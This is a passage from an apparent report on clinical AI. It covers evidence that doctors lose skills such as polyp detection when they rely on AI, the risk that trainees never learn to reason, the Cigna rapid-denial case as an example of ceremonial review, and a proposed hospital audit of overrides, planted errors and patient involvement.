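Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov brought up serrated lesions, which can also lead to cancer but did not count towards the detection rate. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori agreed that doctors might lose more of their ability to find these lesions, because finding them takes more mental effort. They said their study generates a hypothesis and called for trials to test it.

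### Later studies in Norway and Japan

The closest test so far comes from Norway, and Mori worked on it too. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Before the study, six of the doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies and seven between 100 and 1,000. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so its figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

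| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly worse after losing the software. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five points, so a large loss is unlikely but a moderate one is possible. These doctors also gained nothing from the software while they had it. If they mostly ignored it, they had little chance to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors took nearly two years to complete the phases, and what they learned in that time could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

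Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had given it up. Perhaps doctors look less carefully while they are used to having help, and recover once it is gone.

A Japanese study counts against that explanation. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) put the software in half of one centre's examination rooms for three years and compared 4,712 matched colonoscopies (*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*). According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 endoscopists took part. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had started with a high detection rate kept improving, and the others showed no clear change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, presents this as reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software and that the study did not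 cover beginners.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found larger adenomas more often in the rooms without AI, and invasive cancer more than twice as often. The letter suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. The patients were matched rather than randomised, so those with cancer may have ended up in the rooms without AI more often for some other reason. If the letter's explanation is right, the harm came from using the software rather than from losing a skill.

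The Polish result is therefore a good reason to look for deskilling elsewhere, but hospitals should not yet assume that it happens wherever doctors use AI.

### How disuse could weaken a skill

A doctor looking for polyps unaided has to scan the whole image repeatedly, but can wait for a mark to appear when using software that marks polyps. In an experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled less far over colonoscopy images when AI was marking polyps. Doctors who search this way on most days may do the same when the software is off.

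Detection could fall without any loss of ability. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which doctors detected less when they merely expected AI support. Expecting help can make people try less hard within hours, which would fit a fall within three months.

A real loss of skill probably takes longer. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When their firm took it away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

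Diagnostic reasoning may fade less visibly than either. *Deskilling dilemma* argues that clinicians who always have cues to guide them slowly stop generating their own explanations and instead match patients to familiar patterns. They would still do well with most patients but struggle with unusual ones. This is an argument rather than a finding, but if it is right, a hospital that tracked only average accuracy could miss the decline.

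### Trainees who never acquire the skill

Never-skilling means that a trainee never learns a skill because a model did the work from the start. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the term alongside deskilling and "mis-skilling", in which a clinician learns something false from a model's errors.

Simar Bajaj, a medical student at Stanford, and Joseph Sakran, a trauma surgeon at Johns Hopkins, explained in the *Guardian* how relying on AI could keep trainees from learning to reason, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026). When trainees were asked for the possible diagnoses, they used to struggle, give an incomplete list and learn from what they had missed, sometimes with embarrassment. Now they can get a nearly perfect list from OpenEvidence at once. Bajaj and Sakran think that doctors who have forgotten how to reason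 may recover the ability, but that those who never learned may be unable to acquire it later.

There are good reasons to expect this. People usually relearn something faster than they first learned it. An experienced doctor may also notice that a case feels harder than it once did, whereas a trainee has no such memory. Gaps are also harder to fix once training ends, because a consultant who discovers at 45 that she cannot work through an unexplained fall has no supervisor and a full list of patients. The physician Rachael Bedard writes in The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026) that AI has improved her practice but may be harming her students.

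Some of the clearest evidence comes from outside medicine. Lenharo describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The engineers who had used the assistant did particularly badly on questions about finding errors, the skill they would need to check an assistant's work.

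In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, followed by a practice case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The weakest students gained most. Both the students who improved and those who got worse said the AI had influenced them more than those whose accuracy stayed the same did. Students could apparently tell that the AI had swayed them, but not whether it had swayed them in the right direction. Because the study covered only one sitting, it shows that beginners can be swayed by a model's errors, but not whether using one makes them less skilled over time.

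Other studies suggest that AI can teach. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that endoscopists who trained with AI detection later scored better on quality measures than those who trained without it. However, the study used existing records and included only six doctors. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees practised stitching wounds in kidneys outside the body while software showed them the path an expert's needle would take. They also did better than the comparison group in sessions without guidance.

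The stitching software showed trainees what to do but they still had to make every stitch, whereas a chatbot that supplies a list of diagnoses does the exercise for them. Teachers can choose tools that leave trainees to do the part they are there to learn. The limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* quotes an editorial warning that polyp software could be a crutch that hides a trainee's lack of skill until someone removes it. Teachers will not discover that lack of skill unless trainees sometimes work without the software.

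Clinicians' fears of losing skills to AI go beyond what the evidence has shown. Lenharo reports a 2026 survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Doctors who use a particular tool may worry less about it. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a survey of 124 US endoscopists with polyp-detection software, in which a quarter worried about overreliance. The two surveys covered different groups and different questions, and people who are growing dependent on a tool may be poor judges of their own dependence.

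### Whether moral judgement also needs practice

The philosopher Shannon Vallor argued in 2015 that people can lose moral skills just as they can lose manual ones. Like Aristotle's practical wisdom, moral skills come from handling real cases, so people may get worse at judging what is right if machines take over those cases. Vallor had earlier applied this idea to robots that care for the sick and the old. Looking after someone who depends on you can teach patience and empathy, and a person who leaves all of that care to a robot may not learn them. But Vallor also thought technology could support moral skill, for example by relieving carers who are too exhausted to care well.

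In medicine, the danger would be that a doctor who accepts ranked treatments all day rarely has to ask whether a particular patient should have any of them. Alves and Alves compare this with Lois Forer, an American judge who resigned when sentencing guidelines left her too little room to deliberate. The comparison shows how a rule can remove the occasion for judgement, but Forer resigned because she still had the ability to judge and could not use it. Vallor's worry applies better to the judges who came after her and learned the job from the guidelines.

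Neither Vallor nor Alves and Alves offer measurements, and moral skill is much harder to measure than polyp detection because no laboratory test can check a decision about comfort care the way it can confirm that a growth was an adenoma. Researchers could still test part of the skill by giving clinicians a case without AI and recording whether they ask what the patient wants, notice that a relative is answering for her, or recognise that there is a choice to make. They could repeat the test after the clinicians have worked with ranked recommendations for a year.

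AI models could also strengthen clinicians' skills. In the Pennsylvania cancer clinics, a model's risk scores and reminders led oncologists to record about four times as many conversations about patients' goals. Those doctors probably got more practice at one of the hardest moral tasks in medicine.

### Skills that can safely lapse

Patients are not always worse off when clinicians lose a skill. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and health executive who once worried about how younger colleagues trained in laparoscopic (keyhole) and robotic surgery would deal with complications, since they did not know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening it.

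This is one surgeon's recollection, and surgeons still need to open the abdomen for some injuries and emergencies. Keyhole surgeons also replaced one way of operating with another and had to know the anatomy as well as before, whereas a doctor who leaves diagnosis to a model may not learn anything in its place. Still, patients would not have been better off if surgeons had refused keyhole operations to stay in practice at open ones.

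A lapse in skill can be worthwhile if the tool is good enough and nearly always available. Suppose endoscopists find adenomas in 28.4% of patients before they adopt AI, and afterwards in only 22.4% when it is off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points, which would bring the rate with AI to 36.5%. Endoscopists would then find adenomas in more patients than before if the software was on in more than about 43% of examinations (6.0 ÷ (36.5 − 22.4) ≈ 0.43). But if the rate with AI is only 25.3%, as it was in Poland, they would find adenomas in fewer patients than before, however often the software was on.

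Mori and colleagues suspect that the trials overstate AI's benefit, because doctors in the groups without it may already have come to rely on it. Zhou replies that nobody can know this without checking whether those doctors had used AI before. A hospital therefore needs to compare its results with AI against its results from before it had any and from days when the software is off.

### Deciding which skills to keep

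Even when a model does a task reliably, clinicians may still have to notice when it fails, take over from it, or discuss the result with the patient. Hospitals should maintain the skills that clinicians need for any of these duties, and can let other skills involved in the task lapse.

| Skill | If the model fails | To detect its failure | To talk with the patient | Who should keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
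| Recognising a dangerously slow heartbeat | Needed within minutes | Needed | Helps explain a blackout | Every emergency doctor |
| Finding polyps by eye | Needed if the software is off | Needed, because it can miss some | Hardly needed | Everyone who does colonoscopies |
| Opening the abdomen | Needed when keyhole surgery will not do | Not needed | Needed to explain the risk | Enough surgeons to have one on call |
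| Asking a patient what she fears | Needed | Needed, since the model may not know | Essential | Every clinician |
| Calculating a 30-day risk of death by hand | Can usually wait | A rough sense of plausible figures is enough | Only its meaning matters | Nobody at the bedside |

The row on open surgery shows that a hospital can keep a skill even if some of its clinicians lose it, as long as someone who has it can arrive in time. A doctor also doesn't need to perform as well as a model to notice that it has failed. The doctor who saw the woman with the broken hip could not have calculated her risk of death as well as the model, but could see that its account of her fall did not fit her pulse.

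### Practising, supervising and testing

The first step is to choose which skills to keep, and the rest of the programme should follow from that choice. Lenharo reports Mori as saying that deskilling has no established remedy, so hospitals have to rely partly on methods that seem sensible.

The most common suggestion is to schedule time for clinicians to work without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend "AI-off practice" in routine work or in simulation, and Levartovsky and Kopylov propose it for trainees. Bajaj and Sakran compare it with the US Federal Aviation Administration's advice that pilots regularly switch off the autopilot and fly by hand.

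The Polish study shows that switching the software off some of the time may not be enough to preserve doctors' skills. After AI arrived, the endoscopists still did nearly half of their examinations without it, and detection fell in those examinations. The Japanese doctors also had rooms without AI, but their performance did not decline. The evidence is therefore mixed, and neither study was designed to test this kind of practice. Nothing in the Polish report suggests that the doctors used the days without AI to practise, or that anyone told them afterwards what they had missed. Practice probably works better when doctors have a purpose and find out afterwards what they missed.

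Losing these skills can harm patients even if the tool helps them, since a doctor may miss something the software would have marked when the tool is unavailable. Radiologists can keep their skills by reading a scan unaided before turning the software on, so the patient still benefits from it. Endoscopists can practise on recorded examinations in which experts have already found the polyps.

For diagnosis, trainees should reason aloud before they consult a model. In the case of the woman who fell, a trainee might tell a senior doctor that the patient could have tripped, fainted or had a stroke, and explain how to tell these apart. The trainee then asks the model and sees what it adds. If it suggests a slow heartbeat, the trainee has missed something and will remember it. Bajaj and Sakran fear that trainees are losing this experience. Studies such as the one by Everett and colleagues have tested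 how answering first affects accuracy in the case at hand, but they do not show whether doctors who do it reason better a year later.

Supervisors can build on this with DEFT-AI, a method that Raja-Elie Abdulnour and two co-authors proposed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2025. The name stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about using AI. The supervisor first asks the trainee what she thinks is wrong and how she used the model to reach that view. The supervisor then asks what evidence supports the diagnosis and why she trusted the model's answer, tells her where her reasoning was sound or weak, teaches what she lacked, and advises her on how to use AI next time. When asked for evidence, a trainee who had accepted that the woman tripped would discover that nobody saw it happen.

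Abdulnour and colleagues presented this as a teaching method, not as a trial result. Hayden and colleagues also recommend discussing practice cases with teachers, but their study had no comparison group that learned another way. Alves and Alves add that examiners should reward students for explaining their reasoning, not for agreeing with the AI.

Finally, hospitals can test clinicians periodically without AI, though Sánchez describes such tests as a proposal that still needs evaluation. Routine results will rarely reveal one doctor's decline. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 800 colonoscopies in each period, and the Polish endoscopists averaged 34 each without AI after it was introduced. A hospital could instead test a doctor in an afternoon with a fixed set of recorded examinations, some with polyps that are easy to miss.

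Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to measure clinicians' performance with AI separately from their performance without it. A doctor who finds polyps well alone may still believe the software when it misses one, so the test should include some cases where the model shows a wrong answer. Doctors who do badly should get practice and a second attempt before anyone considers restricting their work. Otherwise, doctors will have a good reason to avoid the test.

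## Checking whether deliberation is taking place

A doctor may have the authority to override a model and the skill to judge the case alone, and still sign whatever the model recommends. The record shows the same signature whether the doctor spent ten minutes on the case or one second. One of the best-documented examples comes from health insurance.

### Denials in 1.2 seconds

In March 2023, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported with The Capitol Forum on how the insurer Cigna refused to pay for certain tests and treatments. Software checked whether the patient's diagnosis was one for which Cigna considered the procedure necessary. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor, because many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this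 way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

One patient, a physician, appealed Cigna's denial of a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, but the patient could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna had estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal, so a low number of appeals would have been poor evidence that the reviews were sound. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an appeals process by the number of cases it receives, since people may not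 know about it or may fear the consequences of complaining.

Cigna says the reporting contained many errors. It says the process covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, pays 94% of the claims automatically, and takes place after treatment, so no patient goes without care. It also says the software only matches codes and uses no AI. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information.

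State insurance commissioners and federal lawmakers raised concerns after the report, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'*, and patients sued in California. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) dismissed their claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. But the judge let some of them pursue a claim over how Cigna made the decisions. Their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and the judge held that this did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage, the court had to assume the patients' allegations were true. The two sides were still gathering evidence in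 August 2026, when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had not ruled on whether Cigna did what the patients allege.

California has also passed a law, SB 1120, under which only a physician or another qualified professional can deny care as medically unnecessary, even when an insurer uses AI. It took effect in January 2025, according to Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 1120* (2024), cites a lawsuit against a different insurer, so the law was not simply a response to the Cigna case. The analysis also records that insurers' associations opposed requiring a professional to have the final say.

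The Cigna case concerns bills, and software that matches codes is far simpler than the models hospitals now use. Most of the denials may have been correct under Cigna's policies. But anyone who checked only for a doctor's approval would have found one on every denial. *LAAF* (2026) distinguishes this kind of "ceremonial" review from substantive review, in which someone questions the evidence and reasoning. It warns that review tends to become ceremonial when reviewers have too much to do or the output is fluent enough, and both conditions are common in hospitals.

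### Why the override rate misleads

An obvious way to look for ceremonial review is to count how often clinicians override the model. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes override frequency as one measure of human oversight. If clinicians never override a model that is sometimes wrong, they are probably not checking it. But a higher rate is hard to interpret, as an invented example shows.

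Two hospitals, A and B, each log 500 decisions. In 100 of them, the clinician's first opinion differs from the model's answer. The model is right in 60 of these disagreements and the clinician in 40.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Model right: clinician adopts its answer | 45 of 60 | 27 of 60 |
| Clinician right: clinician keeps own answer | 22 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Overrides | 15 + 22 = 37 | 33 + 4 = 37 |
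| Right answers gained | 45 | 27 |
| Right answers lost | 18 | 36 |
| Net change | 27 more right | 9 fewer right |

Both hospitals report 37 overrides. With the model's advice, clinicians in A make 27 more correct decisions than they would have made alone, while those in B make nine fewer. Copying the model every time would have gained the clinicians in B 60 right answers and lost them 40, so they do worse than either the model or their own unaided judgement. Relative AI reliance (how often clinicians who were wrong adopt the model's right answer) is 75% in A and 45% in B. The gap is wider for relative self-reliance (how often clinicians who were right resist the model's wrong answer), which is 55% in A and 10% in B.

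The example assumes that clinicians record an opinion before they see the model's answer, and that whenever the two disagree, exactly one is right and the clinician chooses one of them. It also assumes that someone can later find out which was right, that nothing changes in the other 400 cases, and that all mistakes matter equally. Real decisions often break these assumptions. For example, nobody can judge whether the choice between surgery and comfort care was right without knowing what the patient wanted.

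Override rates also depend on how the model presents its answers. In *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics*, clinicians overrode 49.3% of diagnoses with a "moderate" transparency level and 14.9% of those with the highest level. The article attributes the difference to greater trust. However, the model assigned the levels itself, based partly on how much supporting data the record contained, and override rates do not measure whether the clinicians were right to trust it more.

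Breaking the rate down can at least suggest where to look. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* recommends doing so by specialty, ward, seniority and role, because a senior specialist who overrides most alerts may need different help from a junior doctor who accepts most of them. It also makes sense to separate stable from critically ill patients, since the clinicians Darla and colleagues surveyed were much less willing to trust AI with the critically ill.

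### What else to measure

The two-hospital comparison is possible only if the hospital records the clinician's first decision, the model's result and the final decision for each case. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping these records and counting changes from right to wrong as well as corrections. It also describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI tool, whose accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. An audit should therefore use the scans and notes that local staff produce, because a model may do much better on a developer's carefully chosen images.

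Even a large log contains few cases that test whether clinicians resist bad advice. Chanda and colleagues recorded 736 decisions in the CORA experiment, but only 48 were such cases, so the 95% confidence interval for relative self-reliance is wide, from 51% to 78%. Narrowing it to about ten percentage points either side of the estimate would take roughly 90 such cases, or more than 1,300 decisions at the same rate.

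The hospital also has to establish who was right. A laboratory result or later scan may settle it, but often the hospital will need reviewers, and the model's answer can sway them too. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) describes a way to limit this influence. Reviewers do not know which system produced a decision, and they can write their own correction before they see a model's draft. In a pilot, all ten reviewers rated the same 50 errors, which lets the researchers check how far the reviewers agree. A hospital could have its own reviewers rate the same few cases before it relies on their verdicts.

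Reviewers should also look at cases where the clinician and the model agreed, because both may have been wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements and asking clinicians for a written reason when they agree with the output as well as when they depart from it. Writing a reason every time would be a burden in routine work, so a hospital might require it for one case in ten, chosen at random after the clinician has decided.

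A written reason is most informative when it includes something about the patient that was not in the model's output. "Agree, because she dreads the pain of being turned in bed" shows that somebody asked her, while "Agree with AI, proceed to surgery" could apply to anyone. Reviewers can also use the notes to check the four dignity questions, starting with whether anyone heard the patient. But a language model can now write a convincing reason in seconds, so someone should occasionally ask the doctor about the case in person.

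Time per case is easy to record, but it is mainly useful for catching impossibly fast reviews, since nobody can read a patient's history in 1.2 seconds. A hospital can set a minimum by timing a few careful clinicians on typical cases. A long time is weak evidence of deliberation, because the doctor may have left the screen open while answering the phone. Short times aren't always a sign of carelessness either, as an experienced radiologist may need only a few seconds for an easy image. Time is an even weaker guide for AI-drafted notes because, as *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation* points out, omissions and changes of emphasis are not always apparent from the text. Reviewers need to compare some notes with recordings, if patients have agreed to that.

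Regular tests without AI are also necessary, because relative self-reliance can stay the same while clinicians become less able to catch mistakes. Suppose the model makes 100 errors, and clinicians working alone would get 40 of those cases right. If they keep their correct answer in 55% of those 40 cases, they save 22 patients from the model's error. If their skills decline until they would get only 20 right, they save 11, but relative self-reliance is still 55%.

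### Testing clinicians with planted errors

Airports test luggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, and the software tells the screener about the test straight afterwards. Hospitals could learn a lot by planting errors in a model's advice in the same way, but another clinician might act on a false result planted in a real patient's record before anyone removed it. The patient would run that risk for the sake of a staff test, without having agreed to it.

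Using copies of closed cases in a separate training system is safer. Staff should know that the hospital runs such tests, though not which answers are wrong, and should learn the results immediately. As with tests of unaided skill, a doctor who does badly should be given practice rather than punished, or staff will warn one another about the cases. But people are more alert when they know they are being tested, so they will probably do better than they would in normal work. A hospital can check this by finding real mistakes its model has made and looking up what clinicians did at the time, which involves no deception.

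*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for such tests. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy and introduces a single error. Some people then get neutral instructions, while others are explicitly asked to check for errors. Comparing the two groups helps identify the cause of a failure. If clinicians find the error only when asked to look, they have the skill but aren't using it, perhaps for lack of time. If they miss it either way, they need training or a different tool. The procedure comes from scientific work, and the paper calls for validation with clinical cases before anyone applies it to patient care.

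### The patient's side

None of these measures shows whether the patient had a part in the decision. Glyn Elwyn and colleagues developed CollaboRATE in 2013 as a short questionnaire to find this out from patients. Patients rate how much effort staff made to help them understand their health issues, to listen to what matters most to them, and to include that in choosing what to do next. Hospitals usually report the share of patients who give the highest mark on all three.

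Paul Barr and colleagues tested CollaboRATE in 2014 on more than 1,300 US adults who watched animated consultations. Scores were higher when the animated doctor involved the patient more, and the scores agreed reasonably well with those from a longer questionnaire. Researchers have since used CollaboRATE in many clinics. Its main weakness is that most patients give high marks, which leaves little room to detect improvement. A patient may also feel fully included because she never learned there was another option.

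With Observer OPTION-5, a trained rater listens to a recorded consultation and scores five things, including whether the clinician explained that there was a choice, asked what the patient preferred and used the answer. Raters can reach good agreement, but training them and scoring recordings takes time. Their scores often correlate only weakly with patients' own ratings, so a hospital needs both. A 2015 review of 33 studies that used OPTION scales found an average score of 23 out of 100, so clinicians were leaving patients out of decisions long before language models arrived. A hospital should measure how well its clinicians involve patients before it introduces a model, or it may blame the model for a problem that already existed.

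The Patient Dignity Inventory, which Harvey Chochinov and colleagues published in 2008, lists 25 possible sources of distress for people near the end of life, including pain, feeling like a burden and not being treated with respect. The researchers tested it on 253 palliative care patients and found it reliable, and others have since validated translations. It is useful for finding out what troubles a dying patient but less suitable for checking a model, because most of the items depend on the illness and a careless decision might affect only one or two of them.

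Trials of AI have rarely used these measures. In 2021, Prakash Jayakumar and colleagues reported a randomised trial of 129 patients with knee arthritis. Some received a decision aid in which AI predicted their own likely results from a knee replacement, and the others received only educational material. Patients with the decision aid gave higher CollaboRATE scores, but the aid also asked about their preferences, so the predictions may not explain the difference. Published trials of AI that advises clinicians do not appear to have used the Patient Dignity Inventory, and few, if any, have used observer scales. So there is little evidence about whether such AI makes patients more or less involved.

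The man with advanced dementia could not answer any of these questionnaires. CollaboRATE has a version for people who speak for a patient, but he has no family, so someone would have to observe how staff treat him.

### A small audit plan

The following plan suits one tool and about 30 clinicians. Researchers have not established the right thresholds, so the ones here are starting points that a hospital can adjust according to how much harm a mistake could do.

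| Measure | Sample every six months | When to act | How people could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes after seeing the model | 100 random disagreements that reviewers can settle | More right answers lost than gained: check another 100. At least 15 more lost: stop showing the advice and find out why | Copying the model's answer into the first opinion |
| Agreements | 50 at random | Three or more shared errors | Reviewers going easy on colleagues |
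| Time per case | All decisions | More than 10% faster than anyone could read the case | Leaving the screen open |
| Planted errors in closed cases | Eight cases per clinician, three with wrong advice | Clinicians follow the wrong advice in 30 of 90 responses | Sharing the answers, or rejecting all advice |
| Written reasons | 30, half of them for following the model | Six or more contain nothing specific to the patient | Having a language model write them |
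| Performance without AI | 20 recorded cases per clinician, once a year | The group's average falls by five points | Rehearsing the test cases |
| CollaboRATE | 200 patients, compared with 200 before the tool arrived | The share of top scores falls by ten points | Giving the form only to satisfied patients |
| Observer OPTION-5 | 20 recorded conversations, with consent | In more than five, nobody asks what the patient wants | Behaving differently for the recorder |

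The samples are large enough to reveal serious problems but not subtle ones. With 100 disagreements, chance can move the net result by about 15 in either direction, so hospital B's loss of nine would justify a second sample but not a firm conclusion. If clinician and model shared an error in 10% of agreements, a sample of 50 agreements would contain at least three shared errors, the threshold, about nine times in ten. The 90 responses to planted errors give a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. The true margins are somewhat wider because answers from the same clinician tend to be similar.

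Some ways of gaming these checks are easy to prevent. Software can lock the clinician's first opinion before it shows the model's answer. An office outside the clinic can send CollaboRATE to every patient. In the planted-error test, the five cases with sound advice will expose anyone who rejects all the advice. Managers should avoid rewarding clinicians for any single figure, because a doctor with a target for overrides can meet it by disagreeing at random.

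Reviewing the 150 disagreements and agreements alone takes 50 hours if two reviewers each spend ten minutes on every case, and they could otherwise spend that time with patients. A hospital with less time could begin with the planted errors and CollaboRATE. For rare decisions with serious consequences, such as hip surgery in very frail patients at a small hospital, collecting 100 disagreements would take years. Two colleagues can instead discuss every case, including what the patient said.

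If an audit finds that review is a formality, adding more review may not help. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone. It argues for measuring how often reviewers succeed instead of assuming that they help. If the model can safely make the decision, the hospital could stop requiring the reviewer's signature where the law allows, as long as it tells patients that software makes the decision. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should be able to ask for a person to reconsider the decision and get reasons for the outcome.

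The hospital cannot remove the reviewer from the case of the woman with the broken hip, because someone has to ask her what she wants. If the audit shows that surgeons sign such recommendations in under a minute, the hospital has to change their schedules so that one of them has time to see her.
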